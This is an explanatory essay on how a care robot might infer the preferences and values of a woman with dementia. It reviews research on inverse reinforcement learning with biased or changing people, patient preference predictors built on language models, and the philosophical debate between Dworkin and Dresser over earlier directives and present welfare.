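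Still, the treatment of beliefs helps to interpret Anna's request for ham. One place on the grid is a noodle shop that has closed. If the person already knows this, walking past it shows nothing about whether they like noodles. Similarly, if Anna no longer connects ham with animals, her request shows nothing about whether she still objects to eating meat.

Even if Anna does know what ham is, its utility to her doesn't show whether eating it goes against one of her values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that inverse reinforcement learning recovers people's preferences but not the rewards that helped produce them. Suppose the pleasure of ham is worth 3 to Anna and her moral objection subtracts 1, leaving a utility of 2. The utility would also be 2 if she had no objection and the pleasure were worth only 2. She would eat ham equally often in both cases,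 but she would be acting against one of her values only in the first. To tell the cases apart, the robot would have to ask her or find evidence of guilt or reluctance.

### When biased choices reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a perfectly rational person is often harder to learn from than some irrational ones. They used simulated people, because researchers have no independent way to check a real person's true reward. To give these people biases, they altered one part at a time of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows. Some of the simulated people were optimistic, short-sighted or overconfident about their control over events, and others were biased in other ways. The researchers then gave an inference program each person's exact bias and used it to estimate that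 person's reward.

In 20 randomly generated decision problems, almost every bias had at least one setting at which the program learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. A driving simulation shows why a bias can help. A far-sighted driver merges into a gap and stays in lane whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed starts to overtake by going off the road, which reveals the preference.

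Anna's case could be similar. When she was well, she might have showered on Tuesday because she was seeing friends on Wednesday, whether or not she enjoyed it. If she now considers only the next few minutes, her answer is better evidence of whether she enjoys showers, but worse evidence of whether she cares about being clean tomorrow. The robot can draw these conclusions only if it knows how far ahead she is thinking.

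The advantage disappears without that knowledge. When the program treated biased people as if they only made random mistakes, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. But Chan and colleagues found that in many cases the program did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. This suggests that it is more important for Anna's robot to find out that she forgets whether she has washed than to measure exactly how often. The evidence comes entirely from simulations, though, and none of the simulated people had anything like dementia.

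### How far a wrong model leads the robot astray

Any model of Anna will be wrong to some degree, and a small error in the model can cause a large error in her estimated utility. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves this for tasks with a continuous range of actions. The proof constructs a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half of the largest possible. The construction is contrived, since the person deviates from the model at precisely the actions that the observer happens to see.

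More encouragingly, Hong and colleagues also proved that, on average, the squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the error in the model, where c measures how sharply the person's choices respond to changes in the reward. The choices must respond smoothly, which roughly means that if an action becomes less attractive as the reward changes in one direction, it can't become attractive again as the change continues.

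For Anna's choice model, the guarantee is much weaker when she is confused. With utilities between −1 and +1, c is about 0.42 in the morning, when β is 2, but only about 0.0099 in the evening, when β is 0.2. The same error in the model could therefore allow a squared error in her estimated utility about 42 times as large in the evening as in the morning, and the robot needs the estimate most in the evening.

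The researchers tested the theory on simulated biases in three grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. They also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Estimates of the pad's location improved steadily as the researchers changed the model from a near-perfect pilot to one that imitated these players. This is good evidence that better models of people help. But the researchers could check the estimates because they knew where the pad was, and nobody has comparable knowledge of what Anna values. The theory also assumes that the data are enough to determine one true reward, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

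### People who change while the robot watches

Most of these methods assume that the person does not change. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated people who were still learning a task. There were 25 possible rewards, so a blind guess would give the true one a 4% probability. When the inference program wrongly assumed that the learners' behaviour was stable, it barely improved on 4% after 181 attempts. It did much better when it allowed for learning, even with some of the details wrong. A learner can be more informative than an expert, because how they change their behaviour after a good or bad outcome shows what they wanted.

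Anna may not provide that kind of evidence. Someone with an intact memory who enjoys a warm shower on Monday is more likely to accept one on Tuesday. Anna may have enjoyed Monday's shower but forgotten it by Tuesday, so her refusal that day doesn't show that she disliked it.

More recent theory has the same limitation. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can be sure of learning from someone whose choices are improving. If the average gap between the person's choices and the best ones shrinks towards zero, the observer can work out which action is best, but has no general guarantee of learning how much better it is than the others. If the person's own estimates of the rewards also settle on the true values and β is known, the observer can recover those differences by averaging the person's choices over time.

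Both sets of assumptions describe people who get better at choosing, whereas Anna's evening choices may become less reliable from month to month. If the robot averaged all her choices, a confused refusal this winter would count as much as a clear one last spring, and confused refusals would make up a growing share of the average. Discarding the older choices would also be a problem, because they may be the last ones Anna made with a clear mind.

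### Preference learning in assistive robots

Assistive robots already use these choice models, mostly to learn how to carry out a task the person wants done. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, had people rank sets of three robot movements. A robot arm handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small social robot made gestures to express emotions. The researchers' algorithm chose movements that were easy to tell apart and that improved as the session went on. Participants rated it 5.50 for ease of use on a scale from 0 to 8, compared with 4.87 for a method that often showed very similar movements. The 14 participants were between 19 and 32 years old. Anna would have to remember all three movements to rank them.

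People also reveal what interests them without answering questions. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) let 25 people customise a robot's videos, sounds and head movements. The researchers recorded which behaviours participants tried and which they ignored, and used this to learn which features of a behaviour mattered to users. With 42 new participants, those features worked better for learning preferences than features that a program had extracted from the robot's behaviour alone. Something similar might suit Anna, since she can pick up one towel and leave another without having to explain why. But browsing a menu shows interest only if the person understands what is on it.

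People with physical disabilities are closer to the users of a care robot. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) reports a study in which ten adults, recruited through a physical disability registry and with an average age of 45, commented in ordinary language on a robot preparing a meal in a simulated kitchen. The method was meant to learn from these comments how fast the robot should move, how often it should notify them and how far away it should stay. Participants had to be able to watch videos and comment on them in speech, text or another form. They may have found it hard to demonstrate a movement, but nothing suggests that their comments were unreliable, whereas dementia can affect both the ability to demonstrate a movement and the reliability of comments.

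*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) is the closest work to Anna's problem. It gives each feature of a task its own β. In its example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee. The person always keeps the cup upright but carries it past a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. When β for the laptop is close to zero, the demonstrations fit both explanations equally well.

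Their robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were paying attention to them. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks them to repeat the task with that feature in mind. Merker and colleagues found that this recovered people's preferences more accurately than random requests or further passive observation, both in simulation and in a study with a real robot arm. If Anna always shuts the bathroom door but washes at different times of day, a robot like this would infer that she cares about privacy and ask her about the time of day.

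This approach has two weaknesses for someone like Anna. It assumes that people can attend to a feature once the robot mentions it, which she may not be able to do by evening. It also uses a language model to decide in advance which features are likely to matter, so the robot might never ask about an unusual concern that is important to her.

How the robot learns also affects how people feel about it. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) cites earlier findings that people value control over how a robot helps them and can feel that a fully autonomous one reduces their agency. A robot that silently inferred Anna's wishes from her behaviour would spare her some questions but give her fewer chances to correct it.

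### Three obstacles in dementia care

Preference learning has worked in areas such as stroke rehabilitation, but Kubota and colleagues give three reasons why most existing methods may not suit long-term use with people with dementia.

Most methods assume people's preferences and abilities stay the same, but in dementia, lucidity can vary within a day and abilities can decline dramatically over months. A robot that once led Anna through a conversation about her routine may later help her more by observing her and telling her carer what it sees.

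Many systems also have a "cold start", meaning they know nothing about the person at first and learn by trying things out. A film recommender does little harm by suggesting a bad film, but if Anna's robot tries out a loud voice or a bright light, it may frighten her before it has learned that she can't tolerate them.

The third obstacle is the burden on carers. A robot can also use inverse reinforcement learning to learn from experts, for example by watching how a therapist treats a patient. For Anna, the experts would be her daughter and her paid carer, who may have neither the time nor the technical knowledge to teach a robot.

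Solving one of these problems can make another worse. If the robot discards old data quickly to keep up with Anna's decline, it soon has almost as little data as in a cold start. Her daughter could fill in the gaps, but she would have to spend more time teaching it.

### Evidence that would identify β for Anna

To find out how reliable Anna's evening choices are, the robot needs choices whose right answer is already known. Suppose her daughter, her carer and Anna herself in the morning all agree that she loves her evening cup of tea, so u = +1. She would accept it 88% of the time if β = 2, but only 55% if β = 0.2. If she accepted 9 cups out of 10, that result would be about 18 times as likely under β = 2 as under β = 0.2. It would then be harder to dismiss her refusals of the shower as random confusion.

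This test assumes something about what Anna likes, but that is a much weaker assumption than one about why she refuses showers. A bigger problem is that tea is easier to understand than a shower, and her β may be lower for complicated choices. A fairer test would use an activity that has several steps and that everyone agrees she enjoys, such as getting ready for a video call with her sister.

The robot can learn only a limited amount by repeating the same question. If Anna's answers change from one minute to the next, her β is probably low. But if she firmly and mistakenly believes that she has already washed, she will say no every time, so consistent answers don't show that she is right.

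The robot can test for a mistaken belief by changing what Anna knows and keeping the rest of the evening the same, for example by showing her the dry towel and the clean clothes still waiting for her. Suppose this fully corrects her belief. She should then accept about 88% of the time if she likes washing, but still only about 20% of the time if she dislikes evening showers. One acceptance would favour the mistaken belief by about 4.4 to 1, and one refusal would favour dislike by about 6.7 to 1. The robot could therefore learn more from a few evenings with the towel than from years of counting. But if the towel doesn't convince her, her refusal is much weaker evidence of dislike.

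Anna's behaviour after she accepts is also useful evidence. If she relaxes once the water is running, her earlier refusals probably had more to do with the idea of a shower, or with getting undressed, than with the washing itself. A carer can likely judge whether she has relaxed better than software can. Kubota and colleagues report that a widely used face-analysis program was fairly accurate for older adults without dementia but much less accurate for those with it. A camera in the bathroom would also offend the modesty that may be causing her refusals.

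All these tests assume that Anna's answers are her own. If the robot keeps asking until she agrees, her agreement partly reflects its persistence. The robot should therefore log how many times it asked and what it said, and give most weight to her first answer.

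## Predicting choices from records, earlier answers and relatives

Anna's answers and behaviour this autumn may not show what she would have chosen with a clear mind. Her robot could try to predict that from her relatives' judgement, the choices of people like her, or what she wrote and said before she became ill. Doctors need the same kind of prediction when a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, so almost all the research concerns medical treatment. Much of it is about preference predictors, statistical or language-model systems that estimate what an incapacitated person would choose.

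### How well relatives predict

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined the results of 16 studies about end-of-life treatment. In such studies, a patient says what they would want in an imagined medical situation, and their surrogate separately predicts the answer. The studies covered 151 situations and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment with them.

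Surprisingly, discussion made no difference. One possible reason is that people talk about these things in general terms, and a remark such as "I don't want to be a burden" doesn't settle whether someone would accept a feeding tube. If Anna's daughter says that she and her mother "talked about all this", the robot should ask what her mother said.

The 68% measures agreement with patients' answers to hypothetical questions, which they might have answered differently once they were ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that most people's end-of-life preferences stay stable, but the article says that about 30% of people change theirs unpredictably. This limits any prediction, whether by a relative or a computer. Shalowitz and colleagues' result doesn't support the article's claim that surrogates are no more reliable than chance, since random guesses about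 whether someone would accept or refuse a treatment would be right only half the time.

Nobody knows whether the figure would be higher for choices about washing and meals. Anna's daughter has watched her mother eat for decades but has never seen her on a ventilator, so she may predict what her mother wants for lunch better than whether she would want resuscitation. But relatives also misjudge how much people with dementia value everyday things such as choosing who helps them.

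### Predictions from similar people

If relatives are wrong about a third of the time, statistics might predict a patient's choices equally well. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* proposed a "population-based treatment indicator". A doctor would enter the patient's characteristics and circumstances into a database and learn what similar patients prefer, for example that 90% of them would want a breathing tube. The doctor could give this figure to the surrogate or, more radically, use it in place of a surrogate.

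The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed a similar idea into the Patient Preference Predictor. It would use large surveys to find out how people's treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age, gender and religion, and then apply those patterns to the patient.

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first machine-learning version. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, a second used the kind of data health records are likely to contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners.

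*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's mean accuracy reached 70.6%. This is only slightly above the 68% for surrogates in the older studies, but those studies asked different people different questions. The comparison with partners is fairer because both predictions concerned the same people and the same decision, although it was a single decision that participants only had to imagine.

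Population data could give Anna's robot a starting estimate before it has learned her own preferences. If four in five women her age prefer a shower to washing with a flannel, the robot should start with odds of 4:1 that Anna prefers a shower. If she then chooses the flannel on two separate mornings, and each choice is three times as likely if she prefers flannels, the odds become 4:9, or about a 69% probability that she prefers the flannel. Two choices would therefore be enough to outweigh the population figure. If the robot had started out 99% sure that she preferred a shower, it would take five, so designers should be wary of letting population figures make the robot very confident.

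Some critics object to this kind of evidence even when it is accurate. They argue that a decision about a patient should rest on that patient's own values, and that treating people according to what others of their age or religion prefer fails to respect them. Anna, for example, was a vegetarian among people who mostly ate meat, so a prediction based on her neighbours would have been wrong about one of the things she cared about most.

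### Predictions from the person's own words

The Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, is a response to this objection. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp and colleagues proposed building it from a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers would fine-tune the model, or train it further, on a smaller collection of texts by or about the patient, such as emails, health records, interviews and social media posts. The model would then predict what the patient would want in the current situation.

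As of April 2026, its proposers had not finished and tested a detailed prototype. Earp and colleagues point to related systems, including one by Park and colleagues (2024), who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and then had a language model answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched people's answers about 85% as well as they matched their own two weeks later. Earp and colleagues write that accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve.

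However, the 85% is not comparable with the surrogates' 68%, which is a plain percentage of correct predictions, with no allowance for patients who might have changed their minds. If people repeated 80% of their own answers after two weeks, for example, a model that scored 85% on this scale would have matched 0.85 × 80% = 68% of their answers.

Marchegiani (2026) makes another objection to the comparison in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. Park and colleagues put each person's whole interview transcript into the prompt instead of fine-tuning a model on the person's texts, so the model could use the person's own words when it answered. Marchegiani expects fine-tuning to be less accurate, and argues that years of emails would probably be too long for a prompt. Anna's robot may avoid this problem, because a short record of her dated statements would easily fit.

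A language model's output can also change substantially with the politeness or vocabulary of the prompt, as one critic of the P4 notes. Earp and colleagues agree that developers would have to test their prompts systematically, but point out that the framing of a question affects people's judgements too. Anna's robot could put the same question to the model in several ways. If the model predicts that she would accept help from "a carer" but refuse it from "a stranger who works for the agency", the robot may be unable to tell whether the wording matters to Anna or only to the model.

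### Training on imagined choices

Many people leave few useful texts. Designers could instead ask a person to make a series of hypothetical choices while they still can, and use the answers to predict their later choices. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the P4's proposers, is working on such a system.

Researchers often collect such answers in a discrete choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between options that differ in several ways. Reed and Ozdemir, in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, describe a test of GPT-4 with 50 synthetic patients based on real patients' choices about cancer care. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions comparing two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. GPT-4 saw some of a patient's answers and had to predict others.

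In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports average accuracies of 70.5% and 69.9% in two experiments with GPT-4. In another experiment, accuracy was 53% after 5 sample questions and 64% after 10, then levelled off. For a choice between two treatments, 53% is barely better than chance. The predictions were more accurate when the options differed more obviously, but a carer is least likely to need help with those choices.

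A model that averages 70% may also fail to distinguish one person from another. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* notes that earlier results of about 70% came from data in which patients' preferences were much alike. A model can do well on such data by learning what most patients want. The study therefore tests GPT-4 on simulated decisions about kidney transplants by patients whose preferences differ. This test is more relevant to Anna, because a system that works best for typical people would be of little use to her robot.

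In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) asked 15 adults aged 41 to 68 to train ACPAgent, a program based on GPT-4o, to make decisions about CPR for them. Participants first chose the activities and goals of care that mattered to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. In each one, they decided whether they would want CPR, and then saw the program's recommendation and its reasons. They could correct it, and the program used their latest answers in the next round.

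Participants accepted the program's recommendation after reading it in 65 of 75 decisions, which the researchers report as 86.7% agreement. In 9 of those 65 cases, the program had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen. It matched the participants' own choices in only 56 of the 75 decisions, or 75%.

Giving every participant the majority's answer to each situation would have matched 53 of the 75 choices, only three fewer than the program matched using information about goals, pain and cost. The comparison is unfair to the program, because nobody knew the majority's answers in advance. Still, the study had too few participants to establish whether the personal information helped at all.

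In the nine reversals, participants may have realised that the program's reasons expressed their values better than their first answers had. One said that it gave her words for what she was feeling. But they may instead have gone along with a fluent argument. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a page about a Singapore project to develop such a system, cites the 86.7% as agreement between participants and the system without mentioning the reversals. If Anna's robot explained why she would want a flannel and then asked whether that was right, it could raise its apparent accuracy by being persuasive. It should get her answer first, and compare its prediction with that answer even if she later changes her mind.

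### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani argues that a fine-tuned predictor is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If the patient's texts contain evidence of what they would want, the predictor can give a useful answer, but the family and doctors would do better to read that evidence directly. If the texts contain no such evidence, the model has to rely on patterns from its general training, so its prediction is no more personal than a population-based one. It is also more misleading, because families may believe it reflects the patient's own values.

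Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Suppose Alice had recently messaged a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. A predictor might correctly conclude that she would refuse life support, but her family would learn more from reading the message, because they could see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking. Fine-tuning discards much of this context.

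In a harder version, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that considered it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. She had recently begun to doubt this and told a friend, but kept expressing the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. The old view appears far more often in her texts, so Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to reproduce it. Developers could give important texts more weight in training, but they would first have to know which ones were important, and they could then show those texts to the family instead.

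Marchegiani's alternative is a Patient Preference Retriever. It would search the patient's texts for passages whose meaning is relevant to the decision. It would show these word for word, with dates and sources, grouped by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors would then interpret them. The following invented example shows how the two systems might handle questions about Anna.

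| Question | What Anna's papers contain | What a retriever would show | What a fine-tuned model might answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would she let a man wash her hair? | A 1994 letter to her sister about refusing a male nurse's help in hospital | The letter, with its date | No |
| Would she rather wash in the morning or the evening? | Nothing on the subject | Nothing | "In the morning", based on other people's habits |
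| Would she eat ham? | Forty years of letters about not eating meat, and a few recent requests for ham | Examples of both, with their dates | No, because the letters far outnumber the requests |

A care robot will probably face cases like the second row most often, because people write about their politics, families and sometimes their deaths, but seldom about what time they like to wash. A model that reports equal confidence in all three rows would hide the fact that it has no evidence in one of them.

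The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence consists of many weak clues. Suppose Anna asked for a woman doctor, always changed under a towel at the beach and always locked the bathroom door. None of these facts settles who may help her wash, but together they suggest an answer. A predictor could combine clues that a busy daughter might never connect. Marchegiani could reply that a retriever should find the clues and leave the daughter to combine them. But a search for passages about washing might miss how Anna changed at the beach.

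Earp and colleagues, writing before Marchegiani, suggest something between the two systems, a predictor that could give reasons for people to examine. For example, it could cite a 1990 email in which a patient, John, wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he could not communicate. This would answer much of Marchegiani's complaint, provided the email exists and is cited accurately. Marchegiani points out that nobody can yet reliably trace a fine-tuned model's output to a particular text in its training data. A predictor for Anna should therefore retrieve the passages first and base its answer on them, so that her daughter can check each one.

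Marchegiani acknowledges that retrieving exact quotations can reveal secrets, such as an affair, and can expose other people who wrote to the patient. Earp and colleagues suggest that people should agree in advance to the use of their data, and that developers can run a model locally so that no texts leave the building. Running the model locally protects Anna's texts from outsiders, but her daughter could still find an unkind letter about herself.

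### Whether a correct guess respects the person

Even a perfectly accurate predictor might fail to respect a patient's autonomy (their right to direct their own life). The philosopher Marco Annoni argues that autonomy depends on taking part in a decision as well as getting the right outcome. For example, if someone correctly guessed which candidate Anna would have voted for, she still would not have taken part in the election.

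Earp and colleagues replied that a P4 would draw on what the patient had said and done, and so would keep the decision connected to their values. Annoni objected that respect for autonomy requires a preference that the patient expressed through an act of self-determination, such as signing an advance directive. In his view, a remark in an email may show an attitude without being a decision. Marchegiani didn't take sides, but noted that a retriever could sometimes find a real decision, for example when someone concludes after a long exchange of messages that they want to donate their organs.

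Other critics argue that respecting patients means understanding their reasons, which they think a language model can't do. Earp and colleagues answer that a family would find it useful to know whether a grandfather would want treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if they never learned why. This reply works well for a single decision that closely matches the prediction, but less well for Anna, because the right response when she refuses a shower depends on why she refuses it.

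Defenders of predictors also make the more general reply that critics should compare predictors with the alternatives families actually have. Few people write advance directives, and those directives often fail to cover the situation that arises. Surrogates make many mistakes under great stress. Some patients have no surrogate, and for them a predictor as accurate as a relative would be an improvement. This is a strong argument for giving doctors some evidence where they would otherwise have none, but it doesn't show that a prediction has the same authority as the patient's own choice.

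Asking people in advance could narrow that gap. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people about what should happen if a car accident left them unable to decide. Of these, 78.9% said a predictor should be part of the process and 15.2% were opposed. Someone who agrees to this beforehand has at least chosen how others will decide for them. Earp and colleagues welcome another proposal, in which a predictor drafts an advance directive that the person can then correct and approve. The prediction would become the person's decision if they really considered it, but the reversals with ACPAgent suggest that some people would approve whatever was in the draft.

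Researchers also disagree about what to predict. Schwan, another commentator, asks whether the target should be the choice a person would make or the one that best fits their values. Earp and colleagues choose the latter. For example, they would not want a predictor to rule out drugs given through a drip because the patient had a morbid fear of needles. This is sensible, but it makes predictors harder to test, because accuracy studies treat the person's own choice as the correct answer. If the system is supposed to correct for irrational fears, a mismatch could mean that it failed or that it worked as intended. Anna's lifelong reluctance to undress near others could count as a value to respect or a fear to work around, and whoever designs the test has to decide which.

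Some surrogates decide according to the patient's best interests rather than by predicting the patient's choice. Of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported the idea of a predictor, and the other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided in this way. But preferences also matter to a patient's best interests, and Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, argue that predictors could improve best-interests decisions. A prediction that Anna would hate being washed by a man is relevant to both approaches, because it concerns what she would choose and what is likely to distress her.

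### Small choices by someone who still has wishes

The studies above tested people who had capacity and asked mostly about rare, serious medical decisions. Anna's robot would have to predict small choices by a woman with moderate dementia, perhaps many times a day. The studies' accuracy figures may therefore not apply to her.

If the robot made 20 predictions a day and was right 70% of the time, it would make about six mistakes a day. Most would do little harm on their own, and Anna could correct some of them, for example by pushing a plate away. But the mistakes would not be independent. If the robot wrongly concluded that she no longer minded being seen undressed, it would repeat the mistake every time she washed. Nobody would review 20 predictions a day about things like towels and sandwiches, though a family and several doctors might spend an hour discussing a single prediction in hospital.

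The objection about autonomy is also more serious for Anna than for an unconscious patient, who has no ability to choose that a prediction could override. On most mornings, Anna can still choose between a flannel and a shower. If the robot puts out only the flannel because it predicts that she will want it, it takes over a decision she could have made, even if its predictions are always right.

Predictions are more useful when they help the robot ask Anna what she wants. If it expects her to prefer the flannel, it can keep a clean one within reach and still offer both options. If her old letters suggest that modesty was important to her, it can ask about privacy first. When she is too tired or ill to answer, it can use the prediction to choose something that is easy to reverse, such as leaving the washing until morning.

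The robot should not present a prediction in Anna's voice. Marchegiani warns that a model fine-tuned on a patient's texts could imitate their style, which might distress the family and make a guess sound like a real wish. If the robot said "I've never let a man wash me" in Anna's phrasing, her daughter would find that harder to question than a plain statement that one letter from 1994 suggests Anna would object to a man washing her.

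The robot should also record its predictions separately from Anna's choices, or it will later mistake its guesses for choices she made. Each prediction should be stored with the evidence for it and the period of Anna's life it describes. A model fine-tuned on her letters would predict that she would refuse ham, and it would probably be right about her at the time she wrote them. Her request for ham at lunch doesn't prove that prediction wrong, because the letters and the request are evidence about what she wanted at different times.

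## When present wishes conflict with earlier or considered values

Knowing exactly what Anna believed in 1990 and what she wants for lunch today would not settle which of the two the robot should act on. Philosophers have debated this kind of choice since the 1980s, mostly with examples about life and death. Anna's wish for ham may not actually conflict with her old conviction, and their arguments apply to it only if it does.

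Vegetarian for Life's *Loss of capacity and requests for meat* gives reasons why someone who seems to be asking for meat may not be. Dementia can affect taste and the ability to recognise foods. A person may simply want what everyone else at the table is eating, and many vegetarians say "sausage" at home when they mean the vegetarian kind. People also forget. Alzheimer's Society's *Making sure your diet and choices are respected as you get older* describes how a man called John found his father, a vegetarian for over 30 years, eating ham sandwiches in hospital.

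People sometimes disagree about whether a person made a request at all. In Vegetarian for Life's *thinking about diet this dementia action week*, a family complains that a care home served their vegetarian mother meat and then told them she had been asking for it. They reply that she had not asked for meat in over 70 years. Anna's robot should therefore log her exact words and what food was on the table at the time.

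To check for a conflict, the robot could remind Anna what ham is when she is rested, and offer her a choice between ham and a plant-based version. If she recoils from the ham, or is just as happy with the plant-based version, she can have her sandwich without going against her conviction. But if on several clear mornings she says, "I know it's pig. I like it," and can't say why she ever avoided it, the conflict is real, and philosophers would disagree about what to give her.

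### Dworkin's case for the earlier decision

The best-known example is Margo, a woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, got to know. She listened to the same songs over and over and could not remember her carers' names, but she enjoyed reading and painting. Firlik described her as "one of the happiest people I have known" (quoted in Bae, 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). In his book *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, while well, had signed a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she developed dementia, and to consider whether doctors should let her die if she now caught a treatable illness.

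Dworkin thought that Margo's earlier decision should prevail, for two reasons. The first concerns her well-being. He distinguished experiential interests, in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from critical interests, in what a person judges to make a life good. A sailor may have a critical interest in the survival of his wooden boat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on substitute decisions, Dworkin believed that someone could serve that interest by looking after the boat even after the sailor had died. Margo's directive expresses a critical interest, while her pleasure in painting is experiential. Dworkin held that critical interests matter more, and that satisfying one can benefit a person who no longer understands it.

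In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, Hawkins (2014) challenges the assumption that a past desire still counts towards a person's good. Her example is Rupina, who refused in advance all treatment for fatal conditions if she developed Alzheimer's disease. Rupina now has the disease, is happy most of the time and is afraid of dying. Hawkins thinks antibiotics would be best for her if she caught pneumonia. She points out that people can achieve what they valued after careful reflection and still find, by their own standards, that they are no better off. But she writes only about well-being, and leaves open whether respect for Rupina's autonomy would still require doctors to follow the directive.

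Dworkin's other reason is autonomy. *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986) asks why anyone should respect a choice that is bad for the person making it. Dworkin rejects the common answer that people usually know their own interests best, because people are also entitled to act against their interests, as smokers do when they wish they could stop. On his "integrity view", autonomy matters because it allows people to shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Someone with serious dementia can no longer do this, but they could when they wrote their directive, and deciding how others would treat them later was part of shaping their whole life. Dworkin calls the authority of such earlier decisions precedent autonomy.

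Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions but pleads for one when he needs it. If the man is of sound mind, Dworkin would give him the blood, even if the man is certain to regret it the next day. If an accident has deranged him and he will be appalled when he recovers, Dworkin would withhold it. The man would regret the transfusion in both cases, so Dworkin concludes that the loss of capacity makes the difference.

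This comparison proves less than Dworkin needs. It shows that future regret isn't enough to override the plea of someone with capacity, but not that regret is irrelevant once capacity is gone, because the deranged man will recover and Margo and Anna will not. A closer comparison would be a man who is permanently deranged and would be glad of the blood for the rest of his life. Many people would give it to him. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* defends the general principle behind that reaction, that respecting a person's autonomy requires honouring only the desires they still have. Dworkin acknowledges that many people would be outraged if doctors let a patient die who was pleading to live. He accepts that there may be good reasons to treat such a patient, but insists that doing so would violate the patient's autonomy.

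Dworkin's two arguments have different implications for Anna's lunch. Precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision about the circumstances the person is now in, and Dworkin says that consistency with someone's former way of life is not enough. Anna's forty years of letters about not eating meat therefore give her no right of precedent autonomy here, because she never said what should happen if she developed dementia and asked for ham. John's mother did leave such an instruction. After John found his father with the sandwiches, she told him, "Please don't ever let me eat meat," and she later developed dementia herself. The argument from well-being applies to Anna even without an instruction. If not eating animals was one of her critical interests, it still counts against giving her the ham, and Dworkin would give it more weight than her enjoyment.

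Both arguments assume that Anna has fallen below a threshold. Dworkin's threshold is a general capacity to run one's life by a coherent set of values, which he says cannot come and go with lucid periods. He suggests that a patient may have lost it if their choices are "radically discontinuous with the values of his previous life". By that test, Anna's request for ham could be evidence that she has lost the capacity that would entitle her to make it. A healthy person who abandoned vegetarianism at 82 would not be suspected of incapacity. If the robot treated a break with the past as a sign of incapacity, it could never learn that Anna had changed her mind.

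### Dresser's case for present welfare

The law professor Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that carers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten patients' death when the patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. She had argued in 1986 that a surrogate's decision can affect only the patient's present and future. In her view, an unfulfilled earlier interest is unfortunate, but nobody can go back and fulfil it, so what matters is how the available options would affect the patient as they are now.

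One of her examples, as Davies retells it in *Diet, Changing Desires, and Dementia*, is a person whose religious or philosophical convictions led them to value physical pain. The person now has dementia, has forgotten these convictions, and is frightened and in pain. Davies thinks withholding pain relief would be indefensible. If so, critical interests don't always outweigh experiential ones.

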